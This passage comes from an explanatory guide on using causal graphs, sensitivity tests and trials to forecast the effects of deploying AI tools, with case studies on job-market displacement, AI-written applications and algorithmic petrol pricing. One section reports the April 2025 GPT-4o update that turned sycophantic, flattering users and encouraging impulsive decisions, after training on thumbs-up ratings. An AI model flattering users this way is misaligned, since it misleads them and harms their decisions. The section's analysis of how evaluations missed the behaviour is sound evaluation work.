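Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list it multiplies unchanged. The term Ba contains the effects of single links, B²a contains the effects along two links, and so on, including trips around loops. Iles and Novak use a similar series to see how much the longer paths add to the effect of one species on another.

The series has a finite sum only if the effects shrink with repetition. With a single loop, the product of the strengths around it has to lie between −1 and 1, and here it is −0.3. With several loops, the condition is that every eigenvalue of B has an absolute value below 1. (An eigenvalue is a factor by which multiplying by B stretches or shrinks some pattern of changes.)

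A computer will often return an answer even when this condition fails. Suppose hurried repairs cause new faults, which lead to more hurried repairs, and the product of the effects around this loop is 1.2. One initial fault leads to 1.2 more, then 1.44, and the number keeps growing. The formula gives 1/(1 − 1.2) = −5, a large fall, even though faults are growing without limit. A dampening loop with a product below −1 can still settle if people adjust gradually instead of all at once. This is why ecologists, whose models change continuously, use a looser condition.

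The formula also assumes that the action lasts. Bioregional Assessments, an Australian government programme that used signed graphs to study how mining affects ecosystems, distinguishes between a press and a pulse. A press is a sustained change that moves a system to a new equilibrium, while a pulse is a sudden change that may push the system away from its equilibrium only temporarily. A permanent rollout is a press, but a six-week trial followed by a return to the old way of working is closer to a pulse, so the −0.063 doesn't apply to it.

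### Running the graph as a fuzzy cognitive map

A fuzzy cognitive map uses the same links but updates every node in steps. Panda and colleagues give the standard rule:

next value of node j = Φ(sum over all nodes i of the current value of i × weight of the link from i to j)

The function Φ keeps each value between 0 and 1. The simplest choice is a threshold at zero, which turns a node on (1) if its sum is positive and off (0) otherwise. The company keeps the rollout node on throughout and uses the strengths above as weights, including −0.5 for the link from the queue back to code changes.

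| Step | Code changes | Review queue | Features released | Defects | Customer losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

At step 3, for example, the sum for defects is 0.5 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.4, so defects switch on. At step 4, the sum for customer losses is 0.4 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.1, so losses stay off. The map then stops changing, with defects on and customer losses off, which matches the direction of both effects in the linear calculation.

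The agreement is partly luck, because the map doesn't account for the size of each change. Features count as fully on although they rise by only 2.3%, and they would still be on if the link from code changes to features were 0.01 instead of 0.3. "Off" can mean either no change or a fall, so the map can't show that the rollout reduces customer losses. If the company replaces −0.5 with the colleagues' average of −0.35, the sum for losses becomes 0.4 − 0.35 = 0.05 and losses switch on. The linear calculation with the same figure still shows them falling, by about 0.3%.

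A smoother function doesn't necessarily help. A common choice is the S-shaped logistic curve, Φ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which is never steeper than 1/4 and so shrinks a change each time it passes through a node. With the company's weights, defects settle at 0.57 without the rollout and at 0.55 with it, so the rollout now seems to reduce defects. The path through the queue passes through two more nodes than the direct link does, so the curve shrinks its effect until the direct link's effect is larger. Barbrook-Johnson and Penn warn about this kind of reversal, and here it happens in a graph of only six nodes.

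The on-off rule can also create cycles. If the link from the queue back to code changes were −1.2, the linear calculation would settle at about 0.58 units of extra code. Under the on-off rule, code changes and the queue would instead switch on and off in an endless four-step cycle. Panda and colleagues' 15-node map of an article about AI also ended in a four-step cycle, which they read as a prediction that generative AI grows in waves. The waves may come as much from the update rule as from anything in the article.

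Barbrook-Johnson and Penn describe a version of the method in which no function limits the size of the values. With the rollout held on, that version repeats the linear calculation and settles at the same figures, including −0.063. If the company trusts its estimates of the link strengths, it should use that version or the formula. The threshold version is better suited to a workshop with only rough weights, where people can watch a change spread and say whether it matches what they expected. In such workshops, modellers often adjust the weights until the map settles. Barbrook-Johnson and Penn say the purpose is to make the output easier to interpret, and the adjusted map is no more accurate as a simulation.

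### How much the guesses matter

Since the strengths are guesses, the company should find out which of them could change its conclusion. The simplest way is to test each strength at half and at twice its original value while keeping the others fixed. With the original strengths and the loop included, customer losses fall by 0.63%.

| Link | Change in losses if the strength is half | Change in losses if it is double |
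|---|---|---|
| Rollout → code changes | −0.52% | −0.86% |
| Code changes → review queue | −1.18% | +0.16% |
| Review queue → defects | −1.09% | +0.29% |
| Review queue → code changes | −0.66% | −0.59% |
| Rollout → defects | −0.43% | −1.03% |
| Defects → customer losses | −0.89% | −0.11% |
| Code changes → features released | −0.05% | −1.78% |
| Features released → customer losses | −0.05% | −1.78% |

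The two links that lead from code changes through the queue to defects can turn the fall into a rise. The link from the queue back to code changes makes almost no difference, so the company would learn little about its customers by measuring it more precisely. Ecologists have found the same in food webs. *How to predict community responses to perturbations* shows that good predictions don't require every link to be measured equally well, and develops a procedure for deciding which links to measure most carefully.

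Several guesses can be wrong at once, so the company should also vary them together. Giordano and Altafini show that one doesn't have to try every combination. If each strength lies in a known range and the system stays stable throughout, the highest and lowest results occur at the corners, where every strength is at one end of its range. Suppose the link from the queue to defects lies between 0.25 and 1.0. The colleagues' estimates put the link from features to losses between −0.2 and −0.6. That gives four corners:

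| Queue → defects | Features → losses | Change in defects | Change in customer losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.2 | +0.2% | −0.40% |
| 0.25 | −0.6 | +0.2% | −1.32% |
| 1.0 | −0.2 | +3.6% | +0.98% |
| 1.0 | −0.6 | +3.6% | +0.06% |

Defects rise at every corner and in every row of the halving and doubling test, so the company can be fairly confident that they will rise, at least within this graph. The company can't tell whether customer losses will rise or fall.

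The ranges don't account for arrows left out of the calculation. A strength of only about 0.2 for the direct link from code changes to defects would cancel the fall in customer losses. The strength would be 1 if the share of faulty changes stayed the same as the number of changes grew. Leaving out this link therefore matters more than any of the guesses in the table, and leaving out the company's rivals might too. The 0.63% fall illustrates the method but would be a poor forecast.

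### Thresholds and delays

Adding up paths only works if each link's strength stays the same over the whole change. In their work on food webs, Iles and Novak state the assumption that the disturbance is small or the effects are close to linear near the starting point. Giving every developer an AI assistant may not be a small disturbance.

Reviewers might, for example, start to hurry only once the queue is 6% longer than usual. The rollout lengthens it by 4.6%, so under this assumption nobody hurries, the assistant's warnings reduce defects by 1%, and customer losses fall by about 1.6%. If the assistant raised output twice as much, the queue would grow by 9.2% and defects could start to rise. A company that tested the assistant with a few teams might see defects fall and wrongly expect the same from a full rollout.

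A link can also depend on a third node. In Wellman's medical example, a cure matters only if the patient has the disease, and he attaches that condition to the link. At the software company, a long queue leads to hurried reading only for changes that a person reviews. If managers respond to the queue by sending half the changes to an automated reviewer, the strength of 0.5 on the link from the queue to defects no longer applies to that half, and the company needs a separate strength for it.

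Delays don't alter the final result if the system settles, but they can reverse the effect in the meantime. Suppose defects drive customers away within weeks, while extra features take nine months to reach customers and persuade them to stay. Until then only defects affect customer losses, which rise by about 0.5% before eventually falling to 0.63% below the baseline. A manager who reviewed the rollout after six months would see more customers leaving and might cancel the licences before the benefit appeared. Delays can also make a dampening loop overshoot. If managers take three months to notice a long queue and three more to hire reviewers, the new reviewers may arrive after developers have slowed down.

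The queue may never settle at a stable length. If developers submit 110 changes a week and reviewers can read only 100, the queue grows by 10 every week. The effect of code changes on the queue then depends on how much time has passed, so no fixed strength can describe that link. The company would need a stock-and-flow model for that part of the graph, but could keep the simple sum for the rest.

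## Finding the links that are missing

The software company tested its forecast by varying the strengths of the links it had drawn, but that test can't reveal a link the company forgot to draw. A graph can lack an outcome, a path, a common cause or a loop, and each omission causes a different kind of error.

### Four omissions

If the company's graph had no node for customer losses, every other figure in it would still be correct, but the company wouldn't learn anything about its customers. A missing outcome is hard to notice because nothing in the results looks odd.

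A missing path makes the total effect wrong by the product of that path's links. Suppose nobody had asked a reviewer, and the graph had no review queue. The only remaining path to defects would run through the assistant's warnings, so defects would appear to fall by 0.10, or 1%. With the queue in the graph, and before adding the loop, they rise by 0.20, so the company would have been wrong to expect fewer defects.

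A missing common cause leads the company to misestimate a link's strength. The company gave the link from the queue to defects a strength of 0.5. Suppose it took this figure from its records, in which months with a 10% longer queue had 5% more defects. Long queues tend to come just before a big release, when developers also write code in a hurry. If their hurry accounts for 3 of the 5 percentage points, the true strength is 0.2. The rollout lengthens the queue without bringing a release any closer, so the lower figure applies. With that strength, the rollout would reduce defects by 0.08%. The company had found that defects rose at every strength it tried for this link, but the lowest it tried was 0.25.

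A missing loop gives the wrong size and the wrong timing. The table compares the company's forecast with what it would have predicted from less complete graphs:

| Graph | Code changes | Defects | Customer losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the queue and the loop | +7.7% | +1.3% | −0.63% |
| Without the loop from the queue back to code changes | +10% | +2% | −0.7% |
| Without the review queue | +10% | −1% | −1.9% |

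Early results can seem to confirm a graph that is missing a loop. In the first weeks, developers submit 10% more changes, as the graph predicts. Then the queue grows, developers slow down, and the increase drops to 7% before settling near 7.7%. If the missing loop is reinforcing, the eventual effect is larger than the graph predicts. For example, if every two repairs introduce one new fault, 10 extra faults eventually become 20 (10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on).

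### When an omission is harmless

The company can ignore anything that affects an outcome equally with or without the assistant. If a supplier's outages cause a few defects every year, those defects are part of the baseline. The company can also leave out a node in the middle of a chain if a single arrow can replace the chain. An arrow of strength 0.3 from code changes to defects would give the same 0.20 as the path through the queue, but the company would no longer see that hiring reviewers might help.

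Weak paths rarely matter, because a path's strength is the product of the strengths of its links. Three links of 0.1 each give a path strength of 0.001. Common causes don't bias the estimate of a link's strength if it comes from a randomised trial, because chance decides who gets the treatment.

An omission can also be harmless for one outcome and serious for another. The missing loop, for example, matters far more for forecasting code changes than for forecasting customer losses.

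### What a trial can measure without a graph

A randomised trial of the rollout avoids most of these problems. If the company randomly chooses which developers get a licence, the later difference in an outcome between the two groups includes the licence's effects along every path, including paths nobody has identified.

A trial can reveal a missing link only if the company measures the affected outcome and runs the trial for long enough. A six-month trial would miss a loss of skill that takes three years to appear. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) adds that people in a trial may pay more attention to a new system than they would in ordinary work.

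The groups must also not affect each other. When one person's treatment changes another person's outcome, statisticians call it interference. The company's developers share their reviewers, so a trial there would suffer from it. Suppose half the developers get a licence, and the links have the same strengths as before:

| | Code changes | Defects in those changes |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with a licence | +8.8% | +0.2% |
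| Developers without one | −1.2% | +1.2% |
| Difference that the trial reports | +10% | −1% |
| Effect of giving everyone a licence | +7.7% | +1.3% |

The extra code lengthens the queue for everybody, so reviewers hurry through both groups' changes. This effect cancels out when the company subtracts one group's result from the other's, so the trial appears to show that the assistant reduces defects. The graph without a queue led to the same wrong conclusion.

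Liu and colleagues describe a real case in which a digital health programme did well in a pilot but proved ineffective in a larger trial. The non-profit that ran it had few staff, so the more patients it served at once, the longer each waited for help.

Interference can also occur through a shared decision maker. If a judge sees a computer's risk score for some defendants and not for others, the scores may change how the judge thinks about all of them. Likewise, a reviewer who finds several subtle faults in machine-written code may start reading everyone's code more carefully.

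### Job seekers in France

One of the clearest measurements of interference comes from a French programme, begun in 2007, in which the government paid private agencies to help unemployed young graduates find work. Earlier trials of such help had mostly found that it worked, but they compared people who received it with people who didn't, and the two groups were often applying for the same jobs.

Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) used two lotteries in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* to find out whether the programme created jobs or only changed who got them. They sorted 235 local job markets into groups of five similar ones. The first lottery determined whether the agencies would offer help to none, 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the eligible job seekers in each market. The second determined which individuals would get the offer. They could then compare people without an offer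 in markets where others were getting help with those in markets where nobody was.

After eight months, people who had taken up the help were 5.7 percentage points more likely to have a long-term job than comparable people nearby who hadn't. An ordinary trial would have reported this as 57 extra jobs per 1,000 participants. But the people nearby were 2.1 points less likely to have such a job than people in places without the programme. Compared with people in those places, participants gained only 36 jobs per 1,000.

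For every 1,000 participants, about 2,300 eligible people in the same places received no help. A 2.1% loss among them comes to 48 more jobs to subtract. On these estimates, the programme caused a net loss of jobs.

Crépon and colleagues warn against taking the negative total seriously, because zero is well within the margin of error. The displacement was significant only at the 10% level, and it appeared among men but not women, for reasons they can't explain. It was largest where jobs were scarce, which makes it more believable, since people who compete for a fixed number of jobs can gain only at one another's expense. Crépon and colleagues also cite studies of other programmes that found little or no displacement. The French results make a good case for measuring displacement, but they don't show how large it will be elsewhere.

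### Job applications written with AI

In the French programme, participants took jobs that others would have got. AI can also affect people who don't use it by changing what others infer from their work. A well-tailored cover letter, for example, used to take effort, and employers treated it as a sign of a capable applicant.

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short projects and send a brief letter with each bid. Employers there get about 60 applications within a few minutes (Tuck School of Business, *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*). Before language models were common, a letter that was one standard deviation more tailored to the job improved an applicant's chances as much as lowering the bid by $26, when most bids were between $30 and $250. Tailored letters also predicted who would complete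 the job successfully. After people began using language models, employers' willingness to pay for a tailored letter fell sharply, and the letters no longer predicted success.

Suppose the platform had tested an AI writing tool on a randomly chosen 1% of applicants. Their letters would probably have stood out, and the trial would have shown that the tool helps people get work. But letters written with the tool would no longer stand out once everyone had it. The link from an applicant's letter to getting hired weakens as other applicants use the tool, so the strength measured in a small trial doesn't apply to a full launch.

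A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of losing informative letters from everything else that language models changed, so Galdin and Silbert built a model of the earlier market and simulated it without those letters. In the simulation, the most able fifth of workers were hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Total hiring fell by only 1.5%, so a company tracking the number of hires might not have noticed the change.

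*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examines an actual launch on the same platform. In April 2023, Freelancer.com gave some of its paying members a tool that writes letters for them. Callbacks to members with access rose about 5% relative to those without it, though this result is not robust. Over the following months, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by about half. It also fell for letters written without the tool, because employers couldn't tell which letters were AI-written. Employers instead gave more weight to applicants' reputation scores, which may make it harder for newcomers to get a first job.

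Cui and colleagues found no change in total interviewing or hiring. If the extra callbacks were real, some of them probably replaced callbacks to other applicants, as in France. The finding is compatible with the simulation, since a fall of 1.5% would be hard to detect. The simulation also assumes that employers learn nothing from letters, whereas tailored letters were still somewhat associated with callbacks after the launch, though no longer with job offers.

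*Labor market signals* (2026), a paper on the same subject, casts doubt on the benefit to users too. It reports that language models improved the letters of weaker applicants most, but mainly in standard passages that had little influence, so applicants did not get more interviews. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using language models placed more value on good letters written by people.

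### Randomising whole groups

The remedy for interference is to randomise units large enough to contain it. Each team at the software company has its own reviewers, so the company could assign the assistant at random to whole teams instead of individual developers. The extra code would then lengthen the review queue only in teams with the assistant, so comparing teams would include the queue's effect.

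The company could also copy the French design by giving licences to nobody in some teams, half the developers in others and everyone in the rest. Comparing unlicensed developers in the half-licensed teams with those in unlicensed teams would show how much the assistant affects colleagues who don't use it.

Randomising groups makes the results less precise. People in the same team resemble one another in their work, so adding more of them provides less information than adding people from new teams. A standard formula shows how much less:

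effective number of people = number of people / (1 + (team size − 1) × correlation within teams)

With 200 developers in 10 teams of 20 and a correlation of 0.2, the trial is about as precise as one with 42 independent developers. Its margin of error is more than twice what it would be if the company had randomised individuals.

Even with 235 markets, Crépon and colleagues had trouble estimating effects precisely. Only 43% of the unemployed graduates who were offered help accepted it, and eligible graduates made up on average 19% of young job seekers. Raising the share of eligible graduates offered help from 25% to 75% therefore raised the share of all young job seekers offered help by less than 10 percentage points. The researchers couldn't tell whether displacement grew with the share of people helped.

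The right unit size also depends on the outcome. Randomising teams works for the review queue, but not for customer losses if the same customers use code from every team. The company would then have to randomise separate products or groups of customers, and it may have only three or four. Crépon and colleagues had a similar problem because they surveyed only eligible graduates. If participants took jobs from less educated applicants, the total doesn't include those losses.

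A company with too few groups for a useful trial can combine the two methods. It can randomise developers to measure the assistant's direct effect on their work, and use the graph to estimate its indirect effects through the shared queue.

### A ChatGPT update that passed its tests

Even a trial without interference can miss an outcome that nobody measures. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

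OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what had changed. Developers train such models partly by having them write answers, scoring the answers and making high-scoring ones more likely. The update added a new score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included more recent data and changes to how the model used its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

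Before the launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard sets of questions, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and chat. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares them with everyone else. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because users had responded well. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy.

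The update reached all users by Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the old version. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode. In it, the company blames too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

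An outcome graph would show the update leading to more agreeable answers, and those answers affecting both users' approval and the quality of their decisions. The A/B test measured approval. Worse, OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up clicks, then used those clicks as one measure of whether the training had worked. If people reward flattery, more flattery improves both the training score and the test result. A longer A/B test would have had the same flaw unless it measured something else.

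OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, the company's published guidelines for the model discouraged it, and research on related problems was under way. So adding sycophancy to a causal graph would probably not have prevented the launch. Someone also needed to measure it and have the authority to delay the update based on the result. OpenAI has since said that it will add sycophancy tests to its launch process and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the numbers look good.

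The software company could make a similar mistake by judging its assistant on how much developers like it. Developers notice right away that they finish sooner, but they may never hear about a defect that reaches a customer months later.

### Searching for what is missing

No method can show that a graph is complete, but several can help find gaps. One is the premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularised. The organiser asks the group to imagine that a year has passed and the rollout has been a disaster. Each person writes down why it failed before anyone speaks. People who hesitate to criticise a plan are often willing to explain a failure they have been told to assume.

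It also helps to run a second version in which the rollout achieved its aim and the company still regrets it. This directs attention to side effects, since nobody can explain the regret by saying that too little code was written. The reviewer might write that she stopped reading small changes. The support worker might write that customers waited days for an explanation of a fault because nobody understood the code that caused it. Each story is a possible path, and the group can check which of its steps are already in the graph.

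Incident records can reveal paths that nobody in the room remembers. The company can try to trace each of its last 20 serious defects through the graph. Suppose four of them came from outside code libraries that a developer had added without telling anyone. The graph has no node for libraries, and an assistant that recommends them could make such defects more common. Published accounts of other companies' failures, such as OpenAI's, can be used the same way. But incident records tend to miss slow or scattered harms, such as a junior developer never learning to find faults unaided.

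Some effects fall on people who have no contact with the deployer. The French job seekers who lost out had never dealt with the agencies, so a survey of participants would have missed them. The company should therefore talk to people outside it, such as its customers' technicians and graduates applying for junior jobs. Asking them what they would do works better than asking about risks. For example, a technician might say that if new features arrived twice as often, he would install updates only every three months. Customers would then wait longer for the features meant to retain them.

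The last method is to go through the graph and ask of each node who else reacts to it. The people who react may be using the information for a purpose that the deployer never considered. Liu and colleagues give the example of credit scores, which lenders use to judge borrowers and some employers use in hiring. At the software company, the answers might look like this:

| Node | Who else reacts to it? | Possible missing link |
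|---|---|---|
| Code changes | Managers deciding on promotions | Developers split their work into smaller changes to raise their count |
| Review queue | The head of engineering | A long queue leads to more reviewers, or to automated review |
| Features released | Customers' technicians | Frequent releases lead them to postpone updates |
| Defects | The repair team | Too many defects force developers to help with repairs |
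| Customer losses | The sales department | Losses lead to discounts and promises of new features |

The last two rows suggest loops. The company had removed the link from defects to new code because a separate team did the repairs, but that reason holds only while the team can keep up. Promises of new features would pressure developers to submit even more code. Rivals also react to several of these nodes, and the company doesn't control what they do.

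Liu and colleagues warn that an evaluation that follows every spillover becomes unmanageable. The company can use its existing forecast to decide which candidates to pursue. If 10% more code changes raised customer losses by about 0.8% through a missing path, that would cancel the forecast fall in losses. Postponed updates might have an effect that large, so the company should ask more technicians about them. The company can add a candidate to the list of exclusions, with a reason, if it is clearly too weak to matter even when combined with the others.

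This threshold doesn't work for missing outcomes, because a missing outcome can matter even if it doesn't affect customer losses. If a bad result on that outcome would lead the company to change or stop the rollout, the outcome needs a node and a way to measure it before the licences go out.

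## Adding the responses of competitors

The software company's graph has no node for the competitors its customers could switch to. The forecast so far is that the company will release more features and fewer customers will leave, which assumes that competitors don't change what they do. If competitors respond by releasing more features too, some of the customers the company expected to keep will leave.

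A competitor response is what a rival does because of the action, which is usually only part of what it does afterwards. Suppose the company releases 3% more features after the rollout and its rivals release 6% more. Most of the rivals were going to buy a coding assistant anyway, so together they would have released 3.6% more whatever the company did. That 3.6% belongs in the baseline, and only the other 2.4 percentage points are a response.

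### How often managers think about reactions

Montgomery, Moore and Urbany looked for this kind of thinking among practising managers in *Reasoning About Competitive Reactions* (working paper 2003, journal publication 2005). MBA students, who didn't know what the study was about, interviewed managers who had changed a price or launched a product in the past year. The students asked what the key considerations had been, and then what questions the manager would ask before making a similar move today. Neither question mentioned competitors. Of the 101 complete interviews, 57 concerned prices and 44 new products.

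| What managers mentioned | Price, recalled | Price, future | New product, recalled | New product, future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal factors, such as costs and profit goals | 83% | 73% | 80% | 77% |
| Only competitors' past or current behaviour | 58% | 33% | 57% | 48% |
| Competitors' future moves, but not their reactions | 11% | 11% | 7% | 2% |
| Competitors' reactions to the decision | 5% | 18% | 2% | 5% |

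Most managers thought about competitors, but mainly about what those competitors had already done. Only 5% (about 3 of 57) recalled considering how rivals would react to a price change. When the managers imagined making a similar decision again, 18% (about 10) considered rivals' reactions, and several regretted not having done so the first time.

The question was open-ended, so some managers may have considered rivals' reactions without mentioning them. Others may have faced decisions in which rivals didn't matter. In the second study rivals did matter, because it used Markstrat3, a business simulation in which teams run competing firms and each firm's results depend heavily on the others' choices. Montgomery and colleagues asked 47 executives playing it what they would consider in three decisions. Rivals' reactions came up in 17% of answers about cutting a price, 4% about choosing a market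 segment and none about raising the advertising budget.

Montgomery and colleagues then showed the combined results to 96 other managers and asked for explanations. About 90% said that internal factors matter more, and 81% pointed to company culture, such as a focus on short-term returns or the need to justify decisions to colleagues. More than half (58%) said that nobody can resolve the uncertainty about competitors. No more than 13% mentioned any one difficulty of the reasoning, such as getting information, and only two managers said that competitors have little effect on one another. Montgomery and colleagues conclude that managers skip reasoning about competitors' responses mainly because they expect to gain little from it. This explanation is less certain than the finding that managers skip the reasoning, because the 96 managers were explaining other people's decisions and the whole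 ranking of factors.

The software company's workshop probably had the same gap. The manager could explain why features keep customers, but nobody asked what competitors would do. As with feedback loops, the organiser should ask about competitors explicitly.

### How often rivals react

Ignoring competitors' reactions would be sensible if they seldom reacted, and in some markets they don't react much. *Competitive Reactions and the Cross-Sales Effects of Advertising and Promotion* (Steenkamp, Nijs and colleagues, 2002), an early version of a study published in 2005, used four years of weekly data on the three largest brands in each of more than 400 consumer product categories in the Netherlands. It estimated how each brand responded when another temporarily cut its price or advertised more.

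In 53.7% of cases, a price promotion drew no promotion in return, and in 82.5% of cases extra advertising drew no extra advertising. Both figures count statistically insignificant reactions as no reaction, so they probably include some small responses. When brands answered a promotion by changing their own price, they retaliated about twice as often as they gave way. The published version, *Competitive Reactions to Advertising and Promotion Attacks*, says that doing nothing was often a sound strategy, and that brands that retaliated often chose ineffective means.

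These findings are compatible with those of Montgomery and colleagues. Managers may rarely think about competitors' reactions partly because reactions are rare, and then be unprepared when one comes. Nearly half of the price promotions did draw some kind of price reaction.

A supermarket promotion is also a poor model for the software company's rollout because it ends after a few weeks, so rivals can wait for it to pass. They cannot wait out a firm that permanently releases features faster. In the terms used earlier for ecosystems, the promotion is a pulse and the rollout is a press. Steenkamp and colleagues found that the average promotion response had a strength of 0.50 in the short run but only 0.01 in the long run, as one would expect when the provocation is temporary.

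Missing a reaction may also do more harm than imagining one. Montgomery and colleagues cite a 1996 simulation by Clark and Montgomery in which managers failed to notice 79% of their competitors' actual reactions, and their performance suffered. Imagining reactions neither helped nor hurt performance. If this holds outside a simulation, the company should add its competitors to the graph and remove them later if there is evidence that they don't react.

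Steenkamp and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, write that a rival reacts only if it notices the move, wants to answer it and is able to. Because the rival has to notice the move, any arrow to a rival should start from the company's features, prices or announcements, which are visible from outside, unlike its review queue or the number of code changes its developers submit.

### Calculating the effect of a response

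With a rival in the graph, the total effect on an outcome is:

total effect = direct effect + (rival's response × effect of that response on the outcome)

The direct effect here is the effect along all the paths that don't go through the rival. The company already has that figure for customer losses, which is −0.07, or a fall of 0.7%, before adding the loop from the queue back to code changes. To include its rivals, it adds one node and two links, both with invented strengths:

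| From | To | Strength | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features released | Rivals' features | 0.8 | Rivals copy what their own customers start asking for |
| Rivals' features | Customer losses | 0.4 | Customers leave for a product that now does more |

The company releases 3% more features, a change of 0.30 in the units used before. Rivals respond with 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.24, and this raises customer losses by 0.24 × 0.4 = 0.096:

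total effect = −0.07 + 0.096 = +0.026

Customer losses now rise by 0.26% instead of falling by 0.7%. The company wouldn't have found this by measuring its existing links more precisely, because none of them is wrong.

Whether losses rise or fall depends on how closely rivals match the company's features. If m is the matching rate, losses rise when 0.30 × m × 0.4 is more than 0.07, or m is more than about 0.58.

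| Matching rate | Change in rivals' features | Change in customer losses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | −0.70% |
| 0.3 | +0.9% | −0.34% |
| 0.58 | +1.7% | about 0% |
| 0.8 | +2.4% | +0.26% |
| 1.0 | +3.0% | +0.50% |

With the loop included, the company releases only 2.3% more features, so rivals have less to match. Customer losses then rise by about 0.11% at a matching rate of 0.8, and they fall if the rate is below about 0.68. Neither calculation includes the direct arrow from code changes to defects, which would increase customer losses in every row.

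Separating rivals' response from what they would have done anyway matters a great deal here. An analyst who treated their whole 6% increase as a response would calculate a matching rate of 2 and predict that losses rise by 1.7%. The analyst would also wrongly conclude that cancelling the rollout would prevent the rivals' whole increase, when it would prevent only the 2.4 points that were a reaction to the rollout.

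Rivals also take time to respond. If they need a year to catch up, the company could see fewer customers leave in the first year and more in the second, and might blame the increase on something else.

### When both sides keep reacting

The calculation above stops after one response, but the company will probably react to its rivals' new features as well. Let b be the strength of the rivals' response to the company and c the strength of the company's response to them. Each full round multiplies the change by bc, so the company's features end up at:

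final change = first change × (1 + bc + (bc)² + …) = first change / (1 − bc)

The rivals' final change is b times that. The calculation is the same as for the loop through the review queue, except that this loop reinforces the change.

Suppose the company adds 5% more features for every 10% its rivals add, so c is 0.5. Then bc = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the multiplier is 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.67. The company's features rise by 5% instead of 3%, and its rivals' features rise by 4%.

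If the extra features cost nothing, customer losses would fall slightly, by 0.1%. But the company needs more code to build them. At the strength it assumed earlier, 5% more features take about 17% more code changes, which lengthen the review queue and let more defects through:

| | Company's features | Rivals' features | Defects | Customer losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals do nothing | +3% | 0% | +2% | −0.70% |
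| Rivals match once | +3% | +2.4% | +2% | +0.26% |
| Both keep reacting | +5% | +4% | +4% | +0.70% |

In the last row, competition has doubled the increase in defects, although no competitor directly affects the company's code. The company bought the assistant to release more features, and it does, but it also has more defects and loses more customers.

As with any loop, the formula fails if the rounds don't shrink, for example when each side outdoes the other by 20%. Price wars can look like this until one side runs out of money or reaches the cost of production, at which point the strengths change. The company should then model that limit directly, because a multiplier can't represent it.

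Rivals might instead decide that they can't keep up and move their developers to a product for different customers. With a matching rate of −0.3, their features for the original customers fall by 0.9%, and the company's losses fall by 1.06% instead of 0.7%.

### Petrol stations in Germany

In both formulas, the company's action has its own effect, and the rival's response adds to it. In some markets, though, an action has no effect unless rivals do the same. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, found this pattern among German petrol stations, where software that sets prices with AI became widely available in 2017. The researchers had unusually detailed records because German stations must report every price change to a public authority. The records cover January 2016 to December 2018, according to a draft of the paper (Assad, Clark and colleagues,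 2020).

The records don't show which stations used the software, so the researchers had to infer it. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary of the accepted paper by two of its four authors, explains that they looked for abrupt changes in how often a station changed its price, how quickly it reacted to competitors, and how it responded to changes in crude oil prices and in local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures had their sharpest change within the same four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, mostly in the summer of 2017, when sellers were promoting such software.

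Stations may adopt software because something else about their business is changing, and that would distort a simple comparison. The researchers therefore relied on decisions made at the headquarters of brands such as Shell. A brand's headquarters might help its stations pay for the software regardless of local conditions. The researchers couldn't observe these decisions either, so they used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as a substitute. The method assumes that headquarters didn't change anything else about pricing at the same time.

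Adoption raised margins by roughly 15% on average, but stations without a local competitor gained nothing. Better demand forecasts should have helped those stations too, so the gain seems to have come from weaker competition. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted. Clark and Ershov report an increase of almost 40% compared with markets where none did. MSI (2024), a marketing research institute, gives 30% in its announcement of a webinar with Ershov, and it isn't clear why the two figures differ.

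Where every station had adopted pricing software, they became more likely to answer a competitor's price cut with an immediate cut, but no more likely to follow an increase. Undercutting a neighbour was therefore no longer profitable. This can happen without anyone agreeing to it, and Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence that any software seller or petrol brand broke the law. They also couldn't tell whether neighbouring stations used the same software.

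For a graph, this means that the link from adoption to margins has no fixed strength. In a market with two stations it looks more like this:

change in margin = gain × (1 if station A adopts, otherwise 0) × (1 if station B adopts, otherwise 0)

The earlier formula would fail here because adoption by station A alone has no effect, and neither does adoption by station B alone. Adding the two effects gives zero, but the real effect is a large increase. A trial at one station would have found no effect on what drivers pay, for much the same reason that the software company drew the wrong conclusion about defects from a trial with half the developers.

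The study shows what happens when all stations in a market adopt, but it doesn't show that one adopted because another had. They could all buy the software from 2017 on, and its availability is a common cause of their adoption. To estimate competitor response, a researcher would need to know whether one station's adoption made its neighbour more likely to adopt than it would otherwise have been.

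### Giving a rival its own decision

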